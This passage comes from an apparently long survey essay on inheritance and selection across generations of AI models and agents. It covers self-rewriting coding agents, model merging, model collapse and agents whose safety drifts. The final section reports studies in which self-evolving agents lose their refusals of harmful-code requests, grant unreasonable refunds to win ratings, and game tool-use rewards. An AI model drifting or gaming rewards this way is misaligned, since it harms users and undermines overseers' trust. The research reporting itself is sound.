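The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while fixing software. The next agent inherits what this one acquired only if the operator saves those tools when the job is done. The agent learns equally well whether or not they are saved, so we can't tell from how much an AI system learns on the job whether Gabora's condition holds.

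### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some agents can edit their own code. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

Each agent consists of a language model with frozen weights and code that controls how the model works. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive. Agents are more likely to be picked if they have higher scores or fewer working children. The language model reads the parent's test records and proposes an improvement, which the parent then makes in a copy of its own code. The child joins the archive if it runs and can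 still edit code.

The tests came from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems, up from 20%. A separate run on Polyglot raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes to the agents included better editing tools and a procedure for trying a problem several times and having a model choose the best attempt.

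These improvements were in the code, not the weights, so they also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run, the first agent solved 19% of the problems and the best one solved 59.5%.

This process is Lamarckian in Koonin and Wolf's strict sense, at least when an edit works. An agent fails at something, and the failure leads to a heritable change that helps its descendants with similar problems. Whatever the language model works out during a test disappears unless it gets into the code. The child inherits the code unchanged, apart from the edit.

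Zhang and colleagues found that selection also matters by removing parts of the system. In one version, they kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent. Agents still wrote their experience back into their code, but the system did worse because one bad edit hampered every later agent. In another version, the first agent made all the edits, even as its descendants improved. Progress was quick at first and then slowed. Neither experiment removed inherited learning altogether, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from inherited learning and how much from selection.

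The archive also kept agents that a breeder selecting only for high scores would have discarded. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, a child scored worse than its parent but later had descendants that beat every earlier agent.

People kept control of the tests and the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments and found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent less safe if the tests measure only coding.

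### Judging an agent by its descendants

If a low scorer can have excellent descendants, an agent's own score may be a poor reason to breed from it. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this. They judge an agent by its clade, the biologists' word for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The ideal measure would be the score of the best agent that the clade will eventually produce. As nobody knows this in advance, they estimate it by

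tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade.

Suppose agent A passes 8 of 20 tests (40%) and its descendants pass 60 of 80, while agent B passes 12 of 20 (60%) and its descendants pass 28 of 80. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to pick A as the next parent, despite A's lower score, because A's clade (A and its descendants together) passes 68% of its tests, while B's passes only 40%.

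Wang and colleagues compared each measure with the best score that an agent's descendants reached. To keep the comparison fair, they left the branch with the best descendant out of the clade's estimate. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the measure used by the Darwin Gödel Machine correlated at 0.29 with the descendants' success, and the clade measure at 0.78. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.63. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the two correlations are closer together on SWE-bench, at 0.41 and 0.51, but further apart on Polyglot.

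The better measure saved a lot of computing. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 problems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% in 517 hours of processor time, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% in 1,231 hours. The two-problem difference in scores could easily be luck, but the difference in time is less likely to be.

The weak correlation of 0.29 makes it hard to forecast AI behaviour from selection. The Grants could predict beak size because finches with large beaks reliably have chicks with large beaks. When agents redesign themselves, we can predict much less about their descendants from which agents do well today. Harris's lineage exponent rests on a similar idea, although it measures how fast a lineage grows rather than how well its members do on tests.

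### Learning from another lineage

Agents that rewrite their own code can also learn from agents outside their line of descent. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Mendel Gödel Machine*, an agent that has failed a task may receive the record of how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. It then edits its code to adopt whatever worked. The system doesn't splice one agent's code into another's, and its family tree records only one parent for each agent. If we applied the Price equation to that tree, everything learned from the second lineage would appear in the transmission term, as if the child had come to differ from its parent on its own.

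With this and another new kind of edit, which compares an agent's results on several tasks, the Polyglot score of an agent using a fairly small Qwen model rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The exchange between lineages resembles Gabora's Self-Other Reorganisation more than anything in the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but test scores still influence which agents become parents.

AI systems can also inherit the process of improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can also change this procedure themselves, so a lineage can pass on better ways to improve.

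### Merged models

Developers sometimes combine models by averaging their weights. If a weight was 2.0 in a common ancestor, and training moved it to 2.4 in one descendant and 1.8 in another, the weight in the merged model is 2.1. Its change from the ancestor, +0.1, is the average of the changes its two parents acquired, +0.4 and -0.2.

A merged model won't necessarily behave like an average of its parents, because small changes in weights can have large or negligible effects on behaviour. A skill may survive the merger, weaken or vanish. Simple averaging also tends to fail for models that started training from different weights, since the same weight may have a different function in each. Merging is therefore a bit like sexual reproduction within a species, except that a developer chooses the parents and can use more than two.

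| Route | What the system acquires | Written back? | How faithfully it passes | Parents | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, deleted conversations | Whatever it picks up in use | No | Not at all | One | Developer |
| Further training of copied weights | Changes to the weights | Yes | Exactly, until later training overwrites it | One | Developer |
| Distillation and synthetic data | Knowledge and habits, sometimes hidden ones | Through training data | Partly | One or many | Developer, who can't see everything in the data |
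| Agent memory and skills | Notes, skills and tools | If somebody saves them | Exact files, uncertain effects | One or many | Agent writes, operator keeps or deletes |
| Self-rewritten code | Edits based on test results | Yes | Exactly, until the next edit | One, sometimes with help from another lineage | Agent edits, people set the tests |
| Merged models | Changes from each parent | Yes | Blended | Two or more | Developer |

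Only the fixed model meets Gabora's condition automatically. The others might meet it in practice if the inherited changes were tiny compared with the effect of selection, but developers use training to make large changes.

### Pope's argument about lost learning

The AI researcher Quintin Pope also starts from the fact that evolution discards what animals learn, but he uses it to argue against the "sharp left turn", a point some people expect at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour doesn't. They cite humans, whose abilities grew very suddenly by evolutionary standards. In a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that the human case had a special cause. Brains learn far faster than genomes change, but for most of history nearly everything a brain learned was lost when its owner died. Once culture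 let people pass more of it on, knowledge accumulated quickly. AI developers already keep the trained weights, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump.

A simple calculation shows why keeping more can matter so much. Suppose each generation learns 100 units of knowledge and passes on a fraction *f* of everything it knows. The amount that a new generation starts with settles at

100*f* / (1 − *f*).

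Each generation starts with about 1 unit if *f* is 1%, and with 100 if *f* is 50%. A species whose *f* rose from 1% to 50% would advance rapidly, much as humans did.

But the same formula is a problem for Pope's argument. Raising *f* from 90% to 99% increases the starting amount from 900 units to 9,900. The actual gain would be smaller, because real learning gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Still, the fact that AI training already keeps most of what it learns doesn't mean that little remains to be gained.

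A more practical objection is that AI systems lose much of what they learn outside training. An agent may spend hours working out how a company's software behaves, then lose that knowledge when the session ends. Across millions of sessions, these losses add up to a large amount of experience, which developers could start saving fairly suddenly. Pope's argument is convincing for the training of a single model but less convincing for deployed agents. He accepts that AI could also speed up its own progress by helping with AI research.

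### How far AI makes its own successors

AI already helps a good deal with that research in at least one company. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

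The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

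METR's figures describe the speed of progress, not heredity. An AI system that writes faster training software helps to produce its successor without making the successor resemble it. It passes on its own traits when it writes the examples that the successor learns from. A company could therefore automate most of its engineering and pass on few habits from one model to the next. Habits like the goblins could also be passed on even if people wrote every line of code.

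## Simulations that compare evolution with and without inherited learning

Researchers can't rerun the history of an AI company's models without inherited learning, but they can run a simulated population both with and without it. They keep the rules for learning, competing and reproducing the same in both runs. In one, usually called Darwinian, offspring receive only what their parents were born with. In the other, usually called Lamarckian, the program stores what the parents learned in whatever it then copies to the offspring, a step known as write-back.

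### The Baldwin effect

In the best-known early simulation, offspring inherited nothing their parents had learned. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) designed it, in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, to show that learning can still steer evolution, as James Mark Baldwin had proposed in 1896. If animals can learn a useful skill, those born with part of it will learn the rest sooner and leave more offspring. Over many generations, inborn ability can then replace some of what earlier animals had to learn.

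Hinton and Nowlan's organisms have brains with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the roughly one million arrangements is useful. A brain with 19 correct connections is as bad as one with none, so selection can't improve brains step by step. Each connection has a gene that makes it present, makes it absent, or leaves it as a switch for the organism to set by trial and error. At the start, half the genes are switches and the rest are split evenly between present and absent, according to *GAs in Scientific Models*, a set of teaching notes. An organism can try up to 1,000 random settings in its life, stopping if it finds the right one.

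About three in every 1,000 of the first organisms have no wrong genes. One with 10 correct genes and 10 switches has 1,024 possible settings and a 62% chance of finding the right one. One with 12 correct genes and 8 switches has 256 possible settings, so it almost always succeeds, and usually sooner. Learning therefore lets selection favour organisms with more correct genes. *How to Shift Bias* reports that in a population of 1,000, average fitness reached about 11.6 after 50 generations, on a scale where an organism born with the right brain scores 20. Without learning, the expected average is about 1. Even 50,000 random guesses, one for each organism in the run, would have about a 5% chance of including the right brain.

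Inborn connections didn't replace learning completely. An organism with three switches left to learn needs only about eight tries to set them correctly, so selection hardly favours fixing them in the genes.

Researchers disagree about how far this result extends. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) reports that learning made the right arrangement about a million times more likely to take over the population. But *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) argues that populations without learning can also evolve quickly on such problems, because selection keeps correct genes together. Hinton and Nowlan called their own example extreme and accepted that the effect matters little where partly correct solutions already help.

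Their simulation satisfies Gabora's condition because offspring inherit no acquired traits. It shows that learning can make selection more effective, but it doesn't test what happens when offspring inherit what their parents learned.

### Evolved rewards and evolved starting points

Evolution can also influence what individuals try to learn. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated organisms that generated their own rewards and learned from them. Selection acted on what counted as a reward, and so indirectly on what the organisms learned to do. Nolfi and Floreano's *Learning and evolution* places this experiment among the early work on this subject.

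If the reward is badly chosen, learning can reduce reproduction. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) let agents decide when to mate and rewarded them according to energy. The agents learned to mate less often. Rewarding mating itself solved the problem. The agents rewarded according to energy resemble the learners with the wrong target in Lo and Zhao's model.

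Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, bred neural networks for their ability to learn. They trained each network briefly and scored it. The best networks passed on the weights they had *before* training, with small random changes. On a task of matching items such as "canary" with attributes such as "fly", scores didn't improve over 4,000 generations. But when trained for longer, the final networks mastered the task in 148 rounds, compared with 1,597 for networks that hadn't evolved.

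This looks like a Baldwin effect, but a reviewer for the journal eLife asked how much selection contributed to the improvement. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, such changes would typically add up to about 0.01 × √4,000 ≈ 0.6, even if the program chose parents at random. Larger starting weights can make a small network learn faster, so random drift might account for part of the improvement. A run with randomly chosen parents would help test this.

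### Robots that inherit learned brains

In *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) compared evolution with and without inherited learning. They evolved simulated robots made of up to ten parts, including blocks and motorised hinges. Each hinge has a small circuit that makes it swing back and forth, and together these circuits form the robot's brain. The genes specify the body's shape and the circuits' weights.

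The robots had 40 simulated seconds to reach two targets in order. Each population had 50 robots and ran for 30 generations, with 25 newborns per generation. Each newborn tested 280 sets of weights, starting from variations on those it had inherited. Its score came from the best set it found, and robots with higher scores were more likely to become parents. A child's body combined the genes of two parents. Its brain came from the fitter parent, with random mutations.

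With write-back, the robot's learned weights replaced the inherited ones in its genes before it reproduced. Without it, the robot learned in the same way but passed on its original weights. Learning did not change the robot's body in either version.

After 30 generations, average fitness was about 25% higher with write-back. The population with write-back reached the other population's final level by about generation 14. However, the best robots without write-back scored 2.5 out of a possible 2.54 or so. Inherited learning therefore made good robots more common and produced them sooner, but it could hardly have improved on the best ones in this task.

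Newborns in the write-back version also performed better before they had learned anything. Inherited weights could instead have been a good starting point for learning without working well at birth.

In both versions, children whose bodies resembled their parents' tended to score higher, and the link was stronger with write-back. This makes sense because a brain tuned to one body works best in a similar one. But the variety of bodies shrank faster with write-back, and Luo and colleagues warn that a population with so little variety might cope badly if its surroundings changed.

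Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that writing learned traits back into the genes is hard when genes affect behaviour indirectly, because someone has to work out which genetic change would produce the learned trait. This problem doesn't arise with the robots, whose genes have a place for every weight, or when developers copy a language model's trained weights.

### When inherited learning hurts

Those robots always moved on flat ground, but in a changing environment a parent's knowledge may be out of date. Sasaki and Tokoro (1999), in *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments with Various Rates of Inheritance*, simulated individuals that had to learn to tell food from poison, and varied how much of this learning their offspring inherited. When the environment changed, populations that inherited less did better, and those that inherited none adapted best. Paenke, Sendhoff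 and colleagues (2007), in *On the Adaptive Disadvantage of Lamarckianism in Rapidly Changing Environments*, similarly concluded that inheriting learned traits speeds up adaptation at first but may leave a population less prepared for the next change.

Robots on changing terrain gave the opposite result. Luo, Miras and colleagues (2024), in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, tested six set-ups, four of which alternated between flat and rugged ground. Robots did better with write-back in all six, by about 33% in the hardest. Fitness dropped suddenly when the ground changed from flat to rugged. With write-back it recovered in the next generation, while without write-back it kept declining for another generation or two.

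de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, offer a convincing explanation for the disagreement. They think inherited learning hurts only when a change is both conflicting and unpredictable, meaning that the old behaviour is wrong in the new conditions and the individual can't tell that conditions have changed. A way of walking that works on one rugged surface usually works on another. But an animal that has learned to eat something will be harmed if it becomes poisonous.

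Experiments on simulated soft robots tested write-back, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned, over 100 generations. When the terrain varied between generations, write-back helped regardless of how much it changed. When the robots instead had to move right in one generation and left in the next, with no signal telling them which, they did better without write-back. The worst results came from combining write-back with a learning method that mostly refines existing behaviour. A method that explored more could partly overcome the poor starting behaviour it inherited.

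A small calculation shows why the direction of change matters. Let the right behaviour be either +1 or −1, and let each individual learn its way across 80% of the distance to it. An individual that starts at 0 always gets to 0.8. If it starts where its parent finished, and the right behaviour never changes, its lineage approaches a perfect 1. If the right behaviour switches every generation, the lineage settles at only 0.67, because each individual has to undo what its parent learned. More generally, if the right behaviour stays the same with probability *p*, the average result is

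0.8 / (1 − 0.2(2*p* − 1)).

This is above 0.8 only if *p* is more than one half. So in this simple case, inherited learning helps if the next generation is more likely than not to need what the last one learned.

de Bruin and colleagues then gave the robots a sensor that indicated which way to go. Write-back became the better option again, and the learning method that had done worst with it now did best. Over several generations, the robots inherited a way of moving that used the sensor to go in either direction. Robots without write-back gained nothing from the sensor, apparently because each one had too little time to learn to use it. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a note that tells it to remove hyphens from surnames only if the airline's website still rejects them.

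Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, simulated agents whose success depended on how well a string of bits matched their environment. Agents that passed on what they learned did best, even when the environment changed quickly. This may be because a change that affects only some of the bits leaves the rest of a parent's knowledge useful. The advantage shrank when Thomsen and Rasmussen increased the penalty for learning.

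Write-back can be a disadvantage even when the goal never changes. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) cites *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (2026) as finding such cases. One known risk is that a population settles on a fairly good solution before it finds a better one.

Inherited learning sometimes makes almost no difference. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) describes networks that adjust their own connections while they perform a task. Populations that inherited these adjustments improved at nearly the same rate as populations that didn't, and reached about the same final performance. The paper suggests that most of the benefit came from learning during the task, so starting with a parent's adjustments added little.

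### Selection alongside write-back

These results count against a strong reading of Gabora, in which selection stops explaining adaptation once offspring inherit much of what their parents learned. In the 2023 robot study, selection apparently continued to improve the bodies while learned changes accumulated in the brains. Luo and colleagues tested this by giving each newborn robot a random body but an inherited brain. The robots' gains from learning still grew over the generations, but more slowly than when they also inherited their bodies, so selection had evidently been favouring bodies that helped robots learn.

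Gabora could reply that the bodies meet her condition, because robots pass on their body genes without learned changes. Her argument would then apply only to the brains. The program selected among brains, but learning also improved them directly, and the comparison can't separate the two contributions because it switches off only the inheritance of learning. Measuring selection's contribution would require a run without selection, for example one that chooses parents at random but keeps write-back.

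Robots that inherited learning without selection might do quite well. With 280 trials in each of 30 generations, a single line of descent would accumulate 8,400 trials without any competition. If these robots improved nearly as much as the selected ones, that would be good evidence for Gabora's claim that inherited learning overwhelms selection, while a much worse result would be good evidence against it.

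A more basic limitation is that Luo and colleagues built selection into their study. They chose a fixed measure of success and wrote a program that bred from the robots that scored well on it, so selection was bound to act on any inherited differences in that score. The study can therefore show that selection and inherited learning work together, but not that selection would matter in a population where nobody had built it in. Gabora and Steel's model has the opposite limitation because it leaves selection out.

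The simulation by Wu and colleagues comes closer to a population without a breeder. Its agents live on a grid of 1,024 sites, where they can rest, harvest food or divide. No program ranks them, but an agent can divide only if it has enough energy and an empty neighbouring site. Selection could still happen, because agents that manage their energy well can leave more offspring.

The main experiments had no mutation, and all the founders inherited the same blank table of preferences. Without write-back, every descendant would inherit that blank table too, and selection would have no inherited differences to act on. Learning supplied all the inherited variation, a little like the way bacteria store fragments of a virus and pass them on to their descendants.

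Wu and colleagues allowed 512 inherited updates per run and measured how long the agents took to fill at least 95% of the grid and keep it that full for several consecutive checks. When offspring inherited what their parents had learned, all 20 populations succeeded, after an average of 2,290 rounds. In another version, the updates were the same size and applied to the same situations, but favoured random actions. Eighteen of the 20 populations still succeeded, but the average across all 20 was 7,160 rounds, counting each failure as 20,000.

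A cruder comparison would have made inherited learning look far more important. When the researchers scattered random changes across the whole table, only two populations succeeded with one method, and none did with another. About a quarter of those changes, measured by squared size, applied to situations an agent could never encounter.

The 18 successes are harder to interpret. Random preferences give a newborn little guidance, so those populations must have relied on relearning, selection among lucky and unlucky newborns, or both. Relearning clearly matters in this simulated world. When Wu and colleagues erased the learned preferences of newborns after the last update, only six of 20 populations filled the grid. Letting those newborns learn four times as fast made up for much of the loss.

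## What experiments show about behavioural drift across generations of models and agents

The robot simulations switch inherited learning on and off but leave selection running throughout. Many experiments on language models include inheritance but no selection among versions, because they follow a single lineage.

Experiments across generations of models and agents are a useful test of what causes behavioural drift. If selection among versions causes it, the traits that spread should help a version get kept or copied, and the drift should stop when competition stops. If inherited learning causes it, behaviour should change in whatever direction the learning step favours, even if the system becomes less useful, and it should keep changing in a lineage without rivals.

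Both causes can act at once, along with chance. Even when each generation is a single model, selection can act on texts if somebody filters what one model writes before the next learns from it. For each experiment we therefore need to know what gets copied and whether some of it gets copied more than the rest.

### Chains of models that pass on a text

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a human-written text and asked it for a new version. A fresh copy of the model then worked from that version alone, and so on for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions (rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it), and ran five chains for each combination. The models' weights never changed and every text had one successor, so there was no selection.

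The texts changed even though they weren't competing with one another. Toxic language disappeared very quickly. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them. The obvious explanation is that each model has its own biases, which affect the text at every step.

Perez and colleagues estimated where each chain was heading by fitting a straight line to the results:

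final value = *I* + *s* × starting value.

For example, if *I* is 300 characters and *s* is 0.4 for length, a text of 1,000 characters ends its first 50-step chain at 300 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 700 characters. A second chain would end at 580 characters and a third at 532. With more chains, the length would approach *I*/(1 − *s*), which is 500 characters, and so would the length of a text that started with 100. Perez and colleagues call this limit an attractor and measure its strength by 1 − *s*. Attractors were strongest when models had to continue a text and weakest when they only had to rephrase it.

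Attractors estimated from the first ten steps agreed fairly well with where the texts were after 50. So a model of transmission alone can sometimes make the kind of forecast that the breeder's equation makes for finches. Forecasting from a single step is much less reliable. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. These models are old now, and current ones probably have different attractors.

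### How a chain amplifies a bias

Researchers who study human language call this kind of process iterated learning. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises a 2007 proof by Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish about ideal learners, who start with some beliefs, called a prior, and revise them according to the evidence. If each learner's only evidence comes from the previous learner, the chain ends up reflecting the prior, whatever the first learner saw.

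Suppose there are two possible rules, A and B. Every learner starts out thinking A is 85% likely and sees one example from the previous learner, which points to that learner's rule 80% of the time. If learners then adopt each rule with the probability they assign to it, in the long run 85% of them will hold A, even if the first one held B. If they always adopt the more likely rule, every later learner will hold A, because even an example pointing to B leaves A 59% likely, so the initial preference becomes universal without any competition.

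Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, proved a result like this for learners who pick the most likely rule, and tested it on language models. In one test, a model invented acronyms. It started with 20 examples, two to ten of which spelled common words. In each round, it read the previous round's acronyms and wrote 20 more. Language models tend to prefer common words, and with no filter, these made up between 44% and 98% of the final acronyms, depending on how many were in the starting examples.

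Ren and colleagues then let only the *uncommon* acronyms through to the next round, so acronyms that spelled a common word left no successors. Common words still made up 22% to 50% of the final acronyms. Their share rose from its starting level for three of the five starting mixtures and fell for only one. If the share holds steady at 40%, the filter removes 40 percentage points in every round and the model's bias adds them back. Ren and colleagues say that the filter successfully restrained the bias. It did compared with the unfiltered runs, but it is striking that such strict selection didn't do more.

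Another test by Ren and colleagues shows what happens to a trait that a filter ignores. Models had to work out which objects switched on a light. One object was named "screen", and the models were told to turn off the screen after the experiment, which inclined them to believe that this object didn't switch on the light. The examples fitted that belief and an alternative equally well. When an outside checker sent faulty rules back for correction, the models' final rules explained more of the examples. The belief about the screen became more common in three of four models and stayed equally common in the fourth.

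*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which each generation of ten small networks learned the meanings of words like "some" and "most" from the previous generation. The meanings were random at first, but over 300 generations they drifted towards a type that was slightly easier for the networks to learn.

### Models trained on model output

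The language models in these tests mostly learned from text in their prompts. When developers instead train each new model on the previous one's output, the change is stored in the weights. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024 how this can lead to model collapse, in which rare kinds of output disappear and the rest become increasingly alike. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if the models train only on synthetic data.

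Part of the cause is sampling error, which resembles random drift in biology. If a model uses a rare construction in one sentence out of 1,000 on average, and writes 1,000 sentences for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A successor trained only on those sentences may never use the construction, even if it was no worse than the others. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists two further causes: limits on what a network can represent, and imperfect training. These can push every generation in the same direction, as a learning bias does.

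Keeping the original data limits the damage. If developers replace the old data in every round, later models can't learn what an earlier model omitted, but if they add the new data to the old, as Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proposed in 2024, later models can still learn it from the original. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the two policies can have sharply different results, but that even adding to the old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. The amount of fresh data also matters. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example in which one tenth of the data in each round is fresh, and the model still moves steadily away from the real distribution.

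Like Harris's locked copies, the original data stays fixed while everything else changes. But unlike those copies, which need selection to spread them, it works within a single lineage by pulling each new model back towards the same place.

### A filter switched on and off

Guo and colleagues come closest to a clean test of selection. They took two open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and had each write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. Because training always restarted from the original weights, only the passages carried anything from one generation to the next. They ran three versions:

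- Every passage went to the next generation.
- A random 70% went.
- The best 70% went, as judged by a larger model that checked whether a reader could answer questions about a passage, whether it contradicted itself, and whether it could be summarised accurately.

The random filter is a clever control, since it shrinks the data by as much as the quality filter does without favouring anything.

Guo and colleagues measured how far sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures. The original text scored 0.41. With no filter, Llama's score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With the random filter it ended at 0.33, statistically indistinguishable from the result with no filter. With the quality filter it ended at 0.48. The quality filter's large effect therefore came from which passages it selected rather than from the reduction in data.

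Models trained on their own output also increasingly wrote regular verb forms, such as "wringed" for "wrung", with or without selection. The share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% with no filter, and from 62% to 71% with the quality filter. The filter prevented nearly two thirds of the drift, though none of its three checks tested verb forms. The remaining nine-point rise was in the same direction as the drift in the unfiltered lineage, so the same learning bias is the most likely cause.

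This is good evidence that both causes can matter in one lineage. But each generation had only one model, so the experiment can't show what happens when whole models compete. Guo and colleagues also never stopped the passages from reaching the next generation, so they didn't test selection without inherited learning.

### When users choose what the next model learns from

The fairest test of selection as an explanation comes from systems where people pick their favourite outputs. Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, and the pictures that users choose can end up in the training data of later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effect of repeating this process over many rounds.

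Suppose 10% of a model's pictures show planes. Users see two pictures at a time, and when only one of them shows a plane they choose it two times out of three. If *p* is the share of planes, the share among the chosen pictures is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 2/3.

The *p*² term covers pairs in which both pictures show planes, and the rest covers mixed pairs. A model that learns this new mixture exactly will produce 13% planes, the next model 17%, and the tenth 73%.

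Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version. If users choose among *K* pictures and *r* measures how much they like a picture, then the average of *e*ʳ rises in each round by at least

((*K* − 1) / *K*) × variance of *e*ʳ / (highest possible *e*ʳ).

This closely resembles the version of Fisher's theorem that Harris derives. The change shrinks to zero as the variation runs out and only the best-liked pictures are left. The proof assumes that each model perfectly reproduces its training data, which sets the transmission term to zero, so it shows the effect of selection alone.

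The same study also tested filtered retraining using a real image generator and ten kinds of picture. In each round the model made 50,000 pictures, and a classifier that favoured planes picked 2,500 for retraining. Within ten rounds the model's output had collapsed to planes. The experiment had no run without the filter, but errors in retraining are very unlikely to have favoured planes by coincidence, so this is a convincing case of selection.

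A second run is harder to interpret. The classifier favoured any picture it could identify confidently, whatever the picture showed, yet the ten kinds became more and more unequal in number. Ferbach and colleagues think some kinds spread because they are easier to identify. That may be right, but retraining on 2,500 pictures at a time could also have unbalanced the mixture by itself, and an unfiltered run would have shown how much. When they mixed in real pictures, the proportions stayed roughly even and the classifier's confidence still rose.

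Users' tastes may also change in response to what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to the model by letting preferences move slightly towards the latest output each round. If the training data consists only of pictures that users chose, almost any kind of picture can take over, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' tastes. With enough fixed reference data in the mixture, the process reaches the same outcome wherever it starts.

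This makes it harder to predict from selection how models will change. Knowing what users like today may not be enough, because the model influences what they will like later. If people got used to goblins, for instance, they might begin to choose answers that mention them. The habit of mentioning goblins would then have an advantage, even if it had first spread without one.

### Agents that learn their way out of safe behaviour

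A self-evolving agent changes its own memory, tools, procedures or weights as it works. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that the self-evolving agents it tested often became less safe.

The largest effect came from notes an agent wrote for itself. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then spent three rounds fixing software and wrote down the strategies it had learned. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the requests, though its weights hadn't changed and no other version was competing with it. Its harmful code succeeded in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its notes only as a reference, it refused 66.9%.

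Selection can't explain this drop, because there was nothing to select between. The *content* of the notes may explain it, but pages of advice on getting code to work might also distract a model from refusing, whatever the agent had experienced. Giving the model equally long notes on an unrelated subject would help settle this.

A customer-service agent's record shows more clearly how a single lesson can make an agent unsafe. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customers and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had apparently concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would not have predicted the collapse.

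Self-training had a more gradual effect. Models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Training selected among answers to coding problems, not among responses to harmful requests, so refusals probably weakened as a side effect of changes to the shared weights, much as mentions of goblins spread to unscored conversations.

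In Shao and colleagues' experiment, agents made a tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the cases were unsafe. This shows that an agent can pass on a flaw to its later work, but the experiment had only one step from making a tool to reusing it, so it can't show drift over generations.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report a drift that seems to have hurt the agent itself. They trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool for hard mathematics, then let it solve easy problems and see its own record. The model lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it, and gained 1.2 units for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On easy problems, the tool usually wasn't worth the extra 0.5 units. Over five rounds, the model's use of the tool on *hard* problems fell from 57.3%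 to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

Han and colleagues call this a shift towards self-interested behaviour, but by the values they assigned, it left the agent worse off on hard problems. The agent avoided about 0.2 units of deductions per hard problem but lost 0.7 in rewards. Selection for net reward on hard problems would have opposed this change. The agent applied a lesson from easy problems to hard ones, where it didn't hold, as we would expect if drift follows the learning step.

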